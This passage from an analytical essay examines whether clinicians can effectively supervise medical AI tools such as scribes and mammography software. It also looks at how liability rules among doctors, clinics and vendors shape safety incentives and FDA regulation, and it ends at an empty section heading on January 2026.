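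Suppose a family doctor works eight hours, or 480 minutes, and sees 20 patients for 20 minutes each. That leaves 80 minutes. If messages and test results take 50, the doctor has 30 minutes to check 20 draft notes, or 90 seconds each. That is enough time to read them, since the figures in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* imply that an average draft takes about 45 seconds to read. But clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft in simulations described in *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care. At that rate, editing all 20 notes would take 90 minutes, an hour more than the doctor has.

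The clinic can easily make the shortage worse by adding patients. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five US institutions spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. If the clinic uses that saving to add a 21st patient, the doctor has ten minutes left for 21 notes, or about 29 seconds each, which is too little time even to read them.

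These figures come from different settings, and a real doctor might correct some notes during the appointment or stay late. But a court could do the same calculation with a clinic's schedule. If the doctor needed 90 minutes and the clinic allowed ten, it would be unfair to blame the doctor alone for a missed error, or to treat their signature as evidence that the scribe was safe.

### What the clinician sees, and in what order

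A clinician also needs something to compare the output with. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room can check the note against their memory of what the patient said, but a colleague who signs it later can judge only whether it sounds plausible and would probably not notice a missing symptom. Omissions were the most common error in the California pilot, occurring in 18% of drafts.

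A radiologist who has the mammogram may still look at it differently after seeing that the software marked it "normal." A natural remedy is to read each scan first without the software's marks and then with them, as readers in the Swedish screening trial did, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*.

Reading an image before seeing the AI's advice may not help much if the radiologist can then change the answer. In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice nearly as often when they saw it after their own reading as when they saw it before. According to AuntMinnieEurope's description of the measure, those who followed it after their own reading had first judged correctly and then switched to the wrong answer.

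The software can record a radiologist's first judgment before it shows its own answer. A clinic could then require a colleague's opinion whenever the radiologist changes "suspicious" to "normal" after seeing the output. In the Aberdeen arrangement, readers see the output only for women they have already cleared, so it can't prompt them to make that change.

### Explanations and warnings

An early randomized test gave little support to vendors' frequent suggestion that clinicians will catch more errors if they see explanations of the software's output. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw image-based explanations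 of those predictions. The small difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, reports a larger benefit in the Milan experiment. In a final round, the six radiologists also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. They then followed wrong advice about half as often as before, in 17.8% of cases when the advice came first and 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most.

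But the radiologists saw the heatmaps only after reading the same mammograms in two earlier rounds. Although the rounds were at least a month apart, practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers' adjusted analysis also implies a smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from about 36% to 24%. The researchers had also altered the advice without changing the image. A heatmap may be useful when it highlights a spot that does not fit the advice, but less so when the software has missed a tumour and so highlights nothing there. Pesapane advises radiologists to treat a heatmap as a reason to look again, never as reassurance, because it shows which areas influenced the software's answer but not why it reached that answer.

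Another approach is to show how uncertain the software's output is. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that AI tools should report a confidence estimate for each case instead of a simple yes or no. The estimate helps only if it is accurate. Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, though a hurried radiologist could easily read it that way.

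A tool's general error rate seems less useful to physicians than information about when it fails. Kottler says radiologists need to know, for example, that a tool is wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved, and not only that it is right 95% of the time. The trial of warnings about ChatGPT's errors does not settle the matter, because physicians saw the model's overall accuracy together with a colour signal for each case. The signal seems the likelier cause of their better scores, since a physician cannot tell from overall accuracy which of six answers to distrust.

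Many clinicians have not been trained to use such information. Knowable Magazine reports that in a 2026 AMA survey, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI, and only 11% had received a lot.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

A radiologist can catch a tumour that AI missed only if they could have found it unaided. The best-known evidence that AI weakens this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and in the three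 months after.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

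AI may not have caused all of the drop in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies that qualified for the study nearly doubled. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the researchers could not measure, especially since the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients in the main comparison had come. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skills.

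On days when the software was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, which strengthens this doubt. An earlier trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth. Either the doctors had become worse even with its help, or there were fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, though their data cannot show which is right. They suggest that trials may overstate AI's benefit if they compare it with doctors whom it has made less careful.

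Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find a loss of skill among thirteen doctors in Norway, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
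|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group had changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The results make a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors, but don't rule out a smaller one. Several of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and improvement with practice could also hide a small loss. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues that found no decline in detection without AI, but it has the same problem.

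The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors may search less carefully while AI is part of their routine and recover once they stop using it. Such a change of habit is easier to believe than experts losing a skill within three months, but it would not reassure patients much, because a supervising clinician normally keeps using the software.

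*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. The greater risk may be to future doctors who never learn to work without AI. The Norwegian study does not address this risk, because even its least experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report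 one.

The same thing happens to radiologists. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The six may also have been more alert because they knew they were being tested. Still, the experiment shows that a clinic can plant known cancers without disrupting its work.

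Cancers are even rarer among scans that AI has labelled normal. At the rates in the German screening programme, a radiologist who reads 10,000 of these scans in a year would find one or two cancers. It is natural, and perhaps reasonable, for a radiologist who has found none for several months to look less closely.

Better software can therefore make supervision worse while making patients safer. Suppose a tool makes 50 serious errors a year and radiologists catch 70% of them, so 15 patients come to harm. A new version makes only 10 errors, but radiologists have learned to trust it and catch 40%, so six patients come to harm. The clinic should prefer the new version. But the radiologists now prevent only four injuries a year instead of 35, which makes their supervision a weaker reason to limit the vendor's liability.

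Kottler suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If a tool is right 95 times in 100 and a radiologist agrees 99 times, the radiologist has accepted at least four errors. But a radiologist who agrees 95 times may have rejected five correct answers and accepted all five wrong ones. Planting errors is a better test because the clinic knows the right answers in advance.

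### Authority to overrule

A clinician who notices an error must also have the power to stop it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives indirect evidence about this power from a hospital where software checked doctors' prescriptions. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. The mandatory alerts probably flagged more dangerous prescriptions, so the power to stop a prescription does not explain the whole difference.

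A doctor assigned to supervise an AI may have little power over its decisions. If a triage system puts a man with chest pain at the bottom of the queue, a doctor who can only send a comment to the system's administrator is not really supervising it. The doctor needs to be able to move him up at once.

Employers can also discourage disagreement with the AI without forbidding it. If a radiologist can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree, and the hospital pays by the number of scans, agreeing is the easier choice. Requiring a written reason for both choices may not help, as the drug alerts showed. A better arrangement would let the radiologist disagree quickly and explain later.

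### A checklist for courts and regulators

A clinician may be able to review the basis for the software's output, as the federal test requires, but have no time to do so. A court or regulator could use the following questions to tell effective supervision from supervision in name only.

| Question | Evidence to request | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the clinician have enough time? | Cases per session, and the time a proper check takes | Health system |
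| Could the clinician see what the software used? | The images, records or recording available on screen | Vendor and health system |
| Did the clinician judge the case first? | A time-stamped judgment from before the output appeared | Vendor builds the feature, health system requires it, clinician uses it honestly |
| Did the software warn of likely errors? | Known weaknesses, and tests of its confidence estimates | Vendor |
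| Were false alarms few enough to take seriously? | Alerts per shift, and the share that were correct | Vendor and health system |
| Had the clinician learned how this tool fails? | Training records and examples of past errors | Vendor supplies the examples, health system provides the training |
| Could the clinician do the task unaided? | Recent results on cases without AI | Health system and clinician |
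| Could the clinician overrule the output at once? | Steps needed to disagree, pay rules and productivity targets | Vendor and health system |
| Did anyone measure the catch rate? | Results from planted errors and later diagnoses | Health system, with the vendor's data |
| Did the clinician examine this case? | Images opened, time spent and changes made | Clinician |

Only the last item is entirely under the clinician's control. A court should not simply count the answers, because one failure can be enough to make supervision ineffective, as when a well-trained radiologist has only four seconds per scan.

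In the mammogram example, suppose the log shows that the radiologist approved the woman's scan after three seconds. If the clinic allowed a minute per scan and colleagues took that long, the radiologist was probably careless. If the clinic scheduled so many scans that everyone spent three seconds on those marked "normal", the clinic would bear much of the responsibility. The vendor would share that responsibility if it had sold the tool by promising that radiologists could read normal scans in three seconds, while instructing them in the manual to examine every image carefully.

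## How liability rules change the conduct of clinicians, jurors and vendors

Liability is supposed to give clinics a reason to spend money on better supervision and vendors a reason to spend it on better software. The strength of that incentive depends partly on whom jurors blame, because even parties who settle out of court bargain over what a jury would probably have done.

### Whom jurors blame

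Trials over AI-assisted care are still too rare to study, so researchers have used mock jurors. In a 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI*, the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or lung cancer in a patient who died after a delay in treatment. Some participants heard nothing about AI, while others learned that AI software had also missed the abnormality or had found it. Some also learned how often the software was wrong.

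Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the comparison groups for the brain-bleed case:

| What jurors heard about the software | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | 72.9% |

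In the lung-cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the software had found the abnormality.

Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" for radiologists who miss what the software caught. The evidence that radiologists benefit when the software is also wrong is much weaker, since the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The mammogram example is a case of this second kind, because the tool and the radiologist both missed the woman's tumour. If jurors reacted to her case as they did to the brain bleed, they would be about evenly split on whether to find against the radiologist before hearing how long the reading took.

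Jurors forgave the radiologist more readily when they knew the AI's error rate. This is a little surprising, because a radiologist who knows that some "normal" results are wrong has a reason to look harder. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise imagine AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Radiologists' lawyers will therefore want the tool's error rates, which the vendor usually holds. A hospital that agrees by contract to keep them confidential could be weakening its own defence.

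In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, 2026), the same group tested whether the order of reading matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The software flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist saw none, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the software's result already on the screen, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the software and then again with it, 52.9% did, although the mistake and the injury were the same.

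Reading twice takes longer, and Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk. But reading twice may protect a radiologist in court while doing little for patients, as the Milan experiment suggested. A clinic could adopt double reading mainly to lower its legal risk and still miss nearly as many cancers as before.

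Doctors also use AI to choose treatments, where the legal worry used to be the opposite. In 2019 the law professor Nicholson Price and colleagues warned in *JAMA* that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed AI advice to depart from it would risk liability if the patient was harmed. According to HealthExec, they saw a similar risk for a doctor who rejected AI advice to give standard care and personalized the treatment instead.

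Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor's response to AI advice. In every version of the scenario, an AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants. These included physicians, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts.

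| What the doctor gave | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American respondents rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the dose, and about 0.3 points higher when the dose was standard. They therefore rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice about the same as one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. The 2019 warning about following unusual AI advice therefore looks overstated, at least for jurors. German physicians were just as comfortable with a colleague who followed nonstandard advice as with one who followed standard advice.

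These ratings are only a rough guide to how juries would decide. Every average is above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant found even the least popular decision fairly reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded nearly half of their American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks, but a court can't screen out inattentive jurors in the same way. Real jurors also hear experts from both sides and deliberate before they decide.

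A more serious gap for the dispute over vendors is that participants in these experiments judged only the doctor and weren't asked to divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the software company. If jurors think AI is nearly infallible, they might be especially hard on a vendor whose product failed, or they might assume that the doctor misused it.

### The doctor's bind

A doctor may harm a patient by following mistaken AI advice or by ignoring a correct warning. Christopher Myers, Yemeng-Lu Myers and Shefali Patil, of Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that this puts an "almost superhuman" burden on physicians. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), they argue that hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors but also to know when to override it, usually without seeing how it reached its answer.

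The three researchers cite studies in which people consistently held the physician more liable for a bad outcome involving AI than the health care organization, the vendor or the regulator. They expect the pressure of being blamed to increase physicians' burnout and errors. According to the McCombs School of Business's *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*, they predict that liability will depend on whom society considers at fault. Their article is an argument and does not measure what doctors do under this pressure. Showing that people blame doctors unduly would also require evidence about who could have prevented the harm. If a radiologist ignored a correct warning about a brain bleed, for example, blaming the radiologist may be fair.

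Radiologists also face more legal risk from clearing a patient the software has flagged than from recalling her. Suppose software marks a spot on a mammogram, and the radiologist thinks the chance of cancer is only 1 in 500. Recalling the woman for an ultrasound has little downside for the radiologist. Clearing her carries a 1 in 500 risk of missing a cancer that the software had marked, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A radiologist worried about lawsuits will recall her. If every radiologist did this, clinics would test 500 women to find one cancer. At $400 per test, this would cost $200,000 and cause the women a good deal of anxiety.

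Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning care they give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. It sometimes helps patients, as it did the woman whose cancer the ultrasound found. But the radiologist's legal risk is a poor guide to when a test is worthwhile, because an unnecessary recall rarely leads to a lawsuit.

In a 1996 study of defensive medicine, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that state laws directly limiting malpractice liability reduced hospital spending on elderly heart patients by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. But Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod (2008) found that caesareans and complications in US births rose after states capped damages for pain and suffering, and fell in states that stopped making one defendant pay another's share of the damages. Doctors seem to have become more careful when they could no longer leave a hospital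 to pay for their mistakes. The way a rule divides liability can therefore matter as much as the total amount.

For AI, most of the evidence on doctors' conduct is indirect. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, but this does not show that they order more tests. Radiologists in the German screening programme rejected about half of the software's alerts, even though each rejection meant ignoring an obvious warning. They face different courts from American radiologists, but they clearly do not always defer to the software.

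Tinglong Dai, a business professor at Johns Hopkins, has modelled mathematically how fear of malpractice suits affects doctors' use of AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) reports the prediction that doctors may avoid AI in the cases where they are most uncertain, which is where a second opinion should help most. The mock-jury results make this easier to believe, since nobody can accuse doctors of ignoring a tool they never opened. Researchers could test the prediction fairly cheaply by using hospital records to compare when doctors open an optional tool with how difficult each case was.

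The three *JAMA Health Forum* researchers want hospitals to give doctors checklists for judging AI advice, track which advice turned out well, and let doctors practise on simulated patients. Those measures would help doctors who don't know when to trust a tool, but would do less for the radiologist with the 1-in-500 spot, who already has a good idea of the odds and recalls the woman anyway.

### Accidents that two parties can prevent

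In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It follows that when either of two parties could prevent a harm, the loss should usually fall on the one who could do so at lower cost. The economist Steven Shavell later worked out how different liability rules affect two parties who can both take care.

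If the vendor spends *x* on safety and the clinicians spend *y*, and each injury costs *L*, the best outcome for everyone together is the one that makes this total as small as possible:

Total cost = x + y + (number of injuries × L)

The number of injuries depends on both *x* and *y*, but each party compares its spending only with its own share of the losses. A vendor that bears a share *k* of the losses has a financial reason to make a repair only if the repair costs less than *k* × (injuries prevented) × *L*.

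Suppose a vendor could spend $2 million to fix a weakness in its tool and prevent 20 injuries that would each cause $500,000 in losses. The fix is worth making because it prevents $10 million in losses. A vendor that bears the full loss would make the fix, but one that bears only 10% would not, because it would spend $2 million to save $1 million.

Suppose clinicians could instead prevent five other injuries by making a million extra checks at $3 each. The checks would cost $3 million and save $2.5 million, so they are not worth making, and clinicians who bear 90% of the losses have no financial reason to make them. When the vendor bears only 10%, neither the vendor nor the clinicians act, and all 25 patients are injured.

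A vendor doesn't have to bear the whole loss to have a financial reason to make the fix. In the example, any share above 20% is enough, because the fix costs $2 million and the loss is $10 million. This favours a moderate reduction in vendors' liability over immunity. But if the fix cost $6 million, it would still be worth making, and the vendor would need to bear more than 60% of the loss. If a legislature sets one share for every product, vendors won't make some of the more expensive fixes that are worth making.

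Shifting liability can also discourage worthwhile checks. If each check cost $2 instead of $3, the million checks would cost $2 million and prevent $2.5 million of losses. Clinicians who bore 90% of the loss would save $2.25 million by checking, so they would do it. If the law made the vendor bear half of the loss, clinicians would save only $1.25 million and would stop checking. The vendor would now make its fix, reducing injuries from 20 to five, but checking could have prevented those five at a reasonable cost.

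In theory, a negligence rule can avoid this conflict. Shavell showed that if courts know how careful each party should have been, and make careless parties pay, both have a reason to take proper care. The vendor would make the $2 million fix because a court would otherwise make it pay for the $10 million loss, and the clinicians would make the $2 checks for the same reason. However, the court has to know that the fix existed, what it cost and how many injuries it would have prevented, and patients have usually failed to prove such things about software. Strict liability for the vendor does not require that proof, but the law then needs another way to keep clinicians careful, such as letting the vendor recover money from negligent clinicians.

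### What the example leaves out

Most injured patients never sue, so a vendor pays a smaller share of the losses than the law assigns it, and even a moderate limit on its liability can stop it from fixing a weakness. Suppose only three in ten patients recover damages. A vendor that is fully liable then expects to pay $3 million for the 20 injuries, so it still makes the $2 million fix. If a new law halves its liability, it expects to pay $1.5 million, less than the fix would cost, and it leaves the weakness in place.

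Lawsuits over medical devices depend heavily on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many injuries and malfunctions in unpublished summaries. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but that the 5.8 million unpublished reports made no difference. Lawyers search the FDA's public database for clients. A cancer that software missed may not appear in any database, because the clinic may not find out about it.

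Reputation can give the vendor a reason to make the fix even when liability doesn't. For the vendor that bears 10% of the loss, the fix costs $1 million more than it saves in liability. If hospitals pay $150,000 a year for the tool, losing seven of them would cost the vendor $1.05 million, which is enough to justify the fix. But hospitals can respond to injuries only if they hear about them, so reputation tends to fail in the same cases as lawsuits. A vendor might also fear the cost of defending itself, even against claims it would win.

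The clinics could also pay for the fix themselves. If 300 clinics bear 90% of the $10 million loss, each expects to lose $30,000, while the fix would cost $6,667 each. But every clinic gets the improved software whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A large hospital chain could solve this by making the fix a condition of its contract. But a contract can also make things worse if it shifts the vendor's share of the loss back to the clinics.

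Insurance weakens the financial effect of liability on both doctors and vendors. American malpractice insurers set a doctor's premium mostly by specialty and location, so one lost case may not cost a radiologist much money. Doctors seem to fear the lawsuit itself, with its years of stress and damage to their reputation. A vendor's insurer could charge more for a tool that misses more cancers, or insist on testing it first, but many medical AI products are too new to have much claims history.

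The FDA could in principle order the repair, regardless of who is liable. Sun and Goldman, writing about drugs, call the agency the main regulator of safety but say that liability after a product reaches the market still gives firms large incentives. The agency also depends heavily on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems, so it will often miss the same weaknesses that patients cannot prove.

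Finally, liability that falls only on doctors can still affect the vendor, because doctors may stop using a risky product. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, model this effect under a federal rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. In their model, a vendor chooses how accurate to make its AI for each of two patient groups, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor is liable for following a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient if the AI is less accurate for that group.

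In Luan and colleagues' model, when liability is low, the doctor uses the AI less for patients for whom it is less accurate, and those patients lose its benefits. As liability rises, the company invests more in accuracy for them, and the doctor starts using the AI for them again. Supporters of a limit could cite this as a reason to leave liability with clinicians and rely on market pressure to improve vendors' tools. However, this only works when liability is fairly high, and Luan and colleagues assume that the doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group. A radiologist who doesn't know that a tool is less accurate on dense breasts won't stop using it for that reason. The model also leaves out malpractice, so it can't be used to estimate how much malpractice liability would be enough.

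### What device makers did when liability changed

The best measurements of how vendors respond come from medical devices in general. Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, during which patients brought about 215,000 cases against 16 of them in large consolidated lawsuits. While a lawsuit was active, about seven years on average, the company was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA with a new product of the same type. For other companies that made that type of device, the drop was about half as large.

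The slowdown ended soon after the lawsuits did and did not spread to the companies' other products. The companies kept filing patents throughout. One reason for the slowdown may be that a safer design can help plaintiffs argue that the old one was defective. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about this. Liability may therefore encourage a company to invent a safer design but discourage it from selling one until the case is over.

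The lawsuits also seem to have made devices safer. Devices that companies introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of injury, death and malfunction, and a smaller share of those reports involved injury or death. During litigation, a larger share of the companies' patents mentioned safety or technical problems. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so reports may have fallen partly because doctors used the new devices less, or on healthier patients. The patents support the safety explanation, but searching them for words such as "safe" and "failure" is a rough way to identify safety research.

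In 2008, *Riegel v. Medtronic* protected makers of devices with premarket approval from most state-law claims, and lawsuits over those devices fell. In *Responses to Liability Immunization*, Gentry and McMichael (2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, which suggests that companies had been holding some products back. They also found that physicians changed how they used devices to treat patients, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to doctors. This evidence is useful for the dispute over AI because manufacturers and physicians responded to the same ruling, but it doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off.

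Liability has sometimes driven companies out of a market. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied suppliers of the polymers used in medical implants. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied material for the implants. Large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers, and innovation in several kinds of permanent implant fell sharply. DuPont had little to gain from such a small market and much to lose. Vaccine makers left their market in the 1970s and 1980s, probably for a similar reason.

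A company that supplies a general AI model to hundreds of small medical vendors could be in the same position as DuPont. If it earns a few thousand dollars from a mammogram start-up and might owe millions for a missed cancer, it could forbid medical use. That is a good reason to be careful about extending liability to every supplier, but a much weaker reason to protect the start-up, which chose to make a medical product and can set its price to cover the risk.

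In a 2017 study that their later paper summarizes, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' malpractice risk, compared with other states. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to want safer equipment, and companies develop it for them. The physician protection the American Medical Association wants could therefore weaken one of the pressures on vendors to make safer products, unless the vendors' own liability replaced it.

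Much of this evidence concerns hardware such as implants, and AI vendors may behave differently. Sending a software update to every clinic is easier than replacing implanted hips, so liability might lead to faster repairs in software than it did in devices. Software vendors can also leave a market more easily because they have no factory to close.

### Which party responds more

Whether moving liability to the vendor protects patients depends on how much the software improves and how much clinicians relax. Suppose, for simplicity, that radiologists accept all of a tool's correct findings. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the tool finds 900 and radiologists catch 50 of the 100 it misses, so 50 women go undiagnosed. A new rule then makes the vendor liable, and the vendor improves the tool, which now finds 920. If radiologists catch 40 of the remaining 80, the number undiagnosed falls to 40. If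 they relax and catch only 25, it rises to 55. The change helps patients if radiologists catch more than 30 of the 80.

Nobody can fill in these numbers yet, and comparing states would give a misleading answer. A state cap on malpractice damages changes the incentives of every radiologist who works in that state but hardly affects a vendor that sells the same software in 50 states. Researchers studying that cap would probably conclude that clinicians respond to liability and vendors do not, even if vendors would respond strongly to a national rule.

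To measure how vendors respond to liability rules, researchers need a rule change that affects a large part of the vendors' sales. The European Union's new product liability rules are a good opportunity to compare vendors that sell mostly in Europe with vendors that sell mostly in the United States, starting before the rules take effect. Researchers would run each version of each tool on the same private set of scans, count the cancers it missed, and record how many weeks the vendor took to fix a reported weakness. They would also have to count the products that vendors withdrew, because a market can look safer after it loses a useful tool.

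Changes in state law would be a good way to test how liability rules affect clinicians. Hospitals on both sides of a state border could use planted scans to measure how many cancers radiologists catch before and after one state changes its law, and record reading times and recalls. A hospital chain could also run a randomized trial in which the vendor agrees to pay for the software's errors at a randomly chosen half of the clinics, and radiologists at every clinic know which terms apply to them. If radiologists at the covered clinics caught as many planted cancers as the others, there would be much less reason to fear that vendor liability makes doctors careless.

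## How supervision and liability affect the speed of deployment

A vendor might hold back a product because it fears lawsuits, but also because the FDA can require evidence before a sale. Since the 1980s, the FDA has tended to ask for less evidence when a professional checks the software's output.

### From "competent human intervention" to the Cures Act

In a 1989 draft policy on computer products, the FDA proposed not to actively regulate decision-support software that allowed for "competent human intervention" before it affected a patient's health. The draft explicitly included artificial intelligence. This was reasonable for the software of the time. Friedman notes in *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* that successful early programs did not use highly complex calculations, so a doctor could usually follow what they did. The FDA never finalized the draft, and withdrew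 it in 2005 because medical software had become too varied for one general policy.

Congress wrote a similar idea into law in 2016. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software is not a medical device, and so is outside the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
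- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition is the modern version of competent human intervention. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how a vendor can meet it. The vendor should say which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how the vendor developed and tested it, and how well it worked in different groups. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and any missing data.

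This condition depends on what the vendor intends and discloses, and nobody has to show that clinicians review the recommendations. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA writes that the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The software remains exempt even if a hospital that buys it gives its doctors 20 seconds per patient. The FDA also lists drug-allergy alerts as exempt functions, and prescribers at the Alabama hospital overrode nearly all of theirs.

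### Three tools under the four conditions

Three of the FDA's examples show how the conditions work. The first is a sepsis alarm. The second marks abnormalities on a scan, like the mammogram tool in the running example. The third uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record, but not the mammogram itself, to list options for follow-up.

| Condition | Sepsis alarm | Mammogram detection tool | Follow-up adviser |
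|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met, if it uses only laboratory results and occasional vital signs | Not met | Met |
| Ordinary medical information | Met | Not met | Met |
| Supports the clinician without directing them | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Clinician can review the basis | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Can be met | Not met until the vendor discloses more |

The sepsis alarm is a device because it gives a specific warning about a life-threatening condition, and a nurse or doctor who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the warning. If it also analysed hourly heart-rate readings, it would fail the first two conditions as well, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern rather than ordinary medical information.

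The mammogram tool analyses an image, so it is a device no matter how well radiologists can check it. Congress therefore did not let supervision replace FDA review for most of the products in the earlier sections.

The vendor of the follow-up adviser trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and told doctors so. The FDA still counts it as a device because doctors cannot see which parts of the record it used, how common dense breasts were in the data, or which facts most influenced the advice. If the vendor published all this, the FDA would stop counting the software as a device, even though it would be no more accurate. The disclosures would help doctors who read them, but the vendor would no longer need to show the FDA that the tool works.

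The exemption lets the vendor reach the market months sooner, but the vendor cannot then use preemption as a defence in state court. The vendor could still cite its disclosures as evidence that it warned the doctor properly, though the patient could use the same documents to show that the vendor knew about a weakness.

### What changed in January 2026

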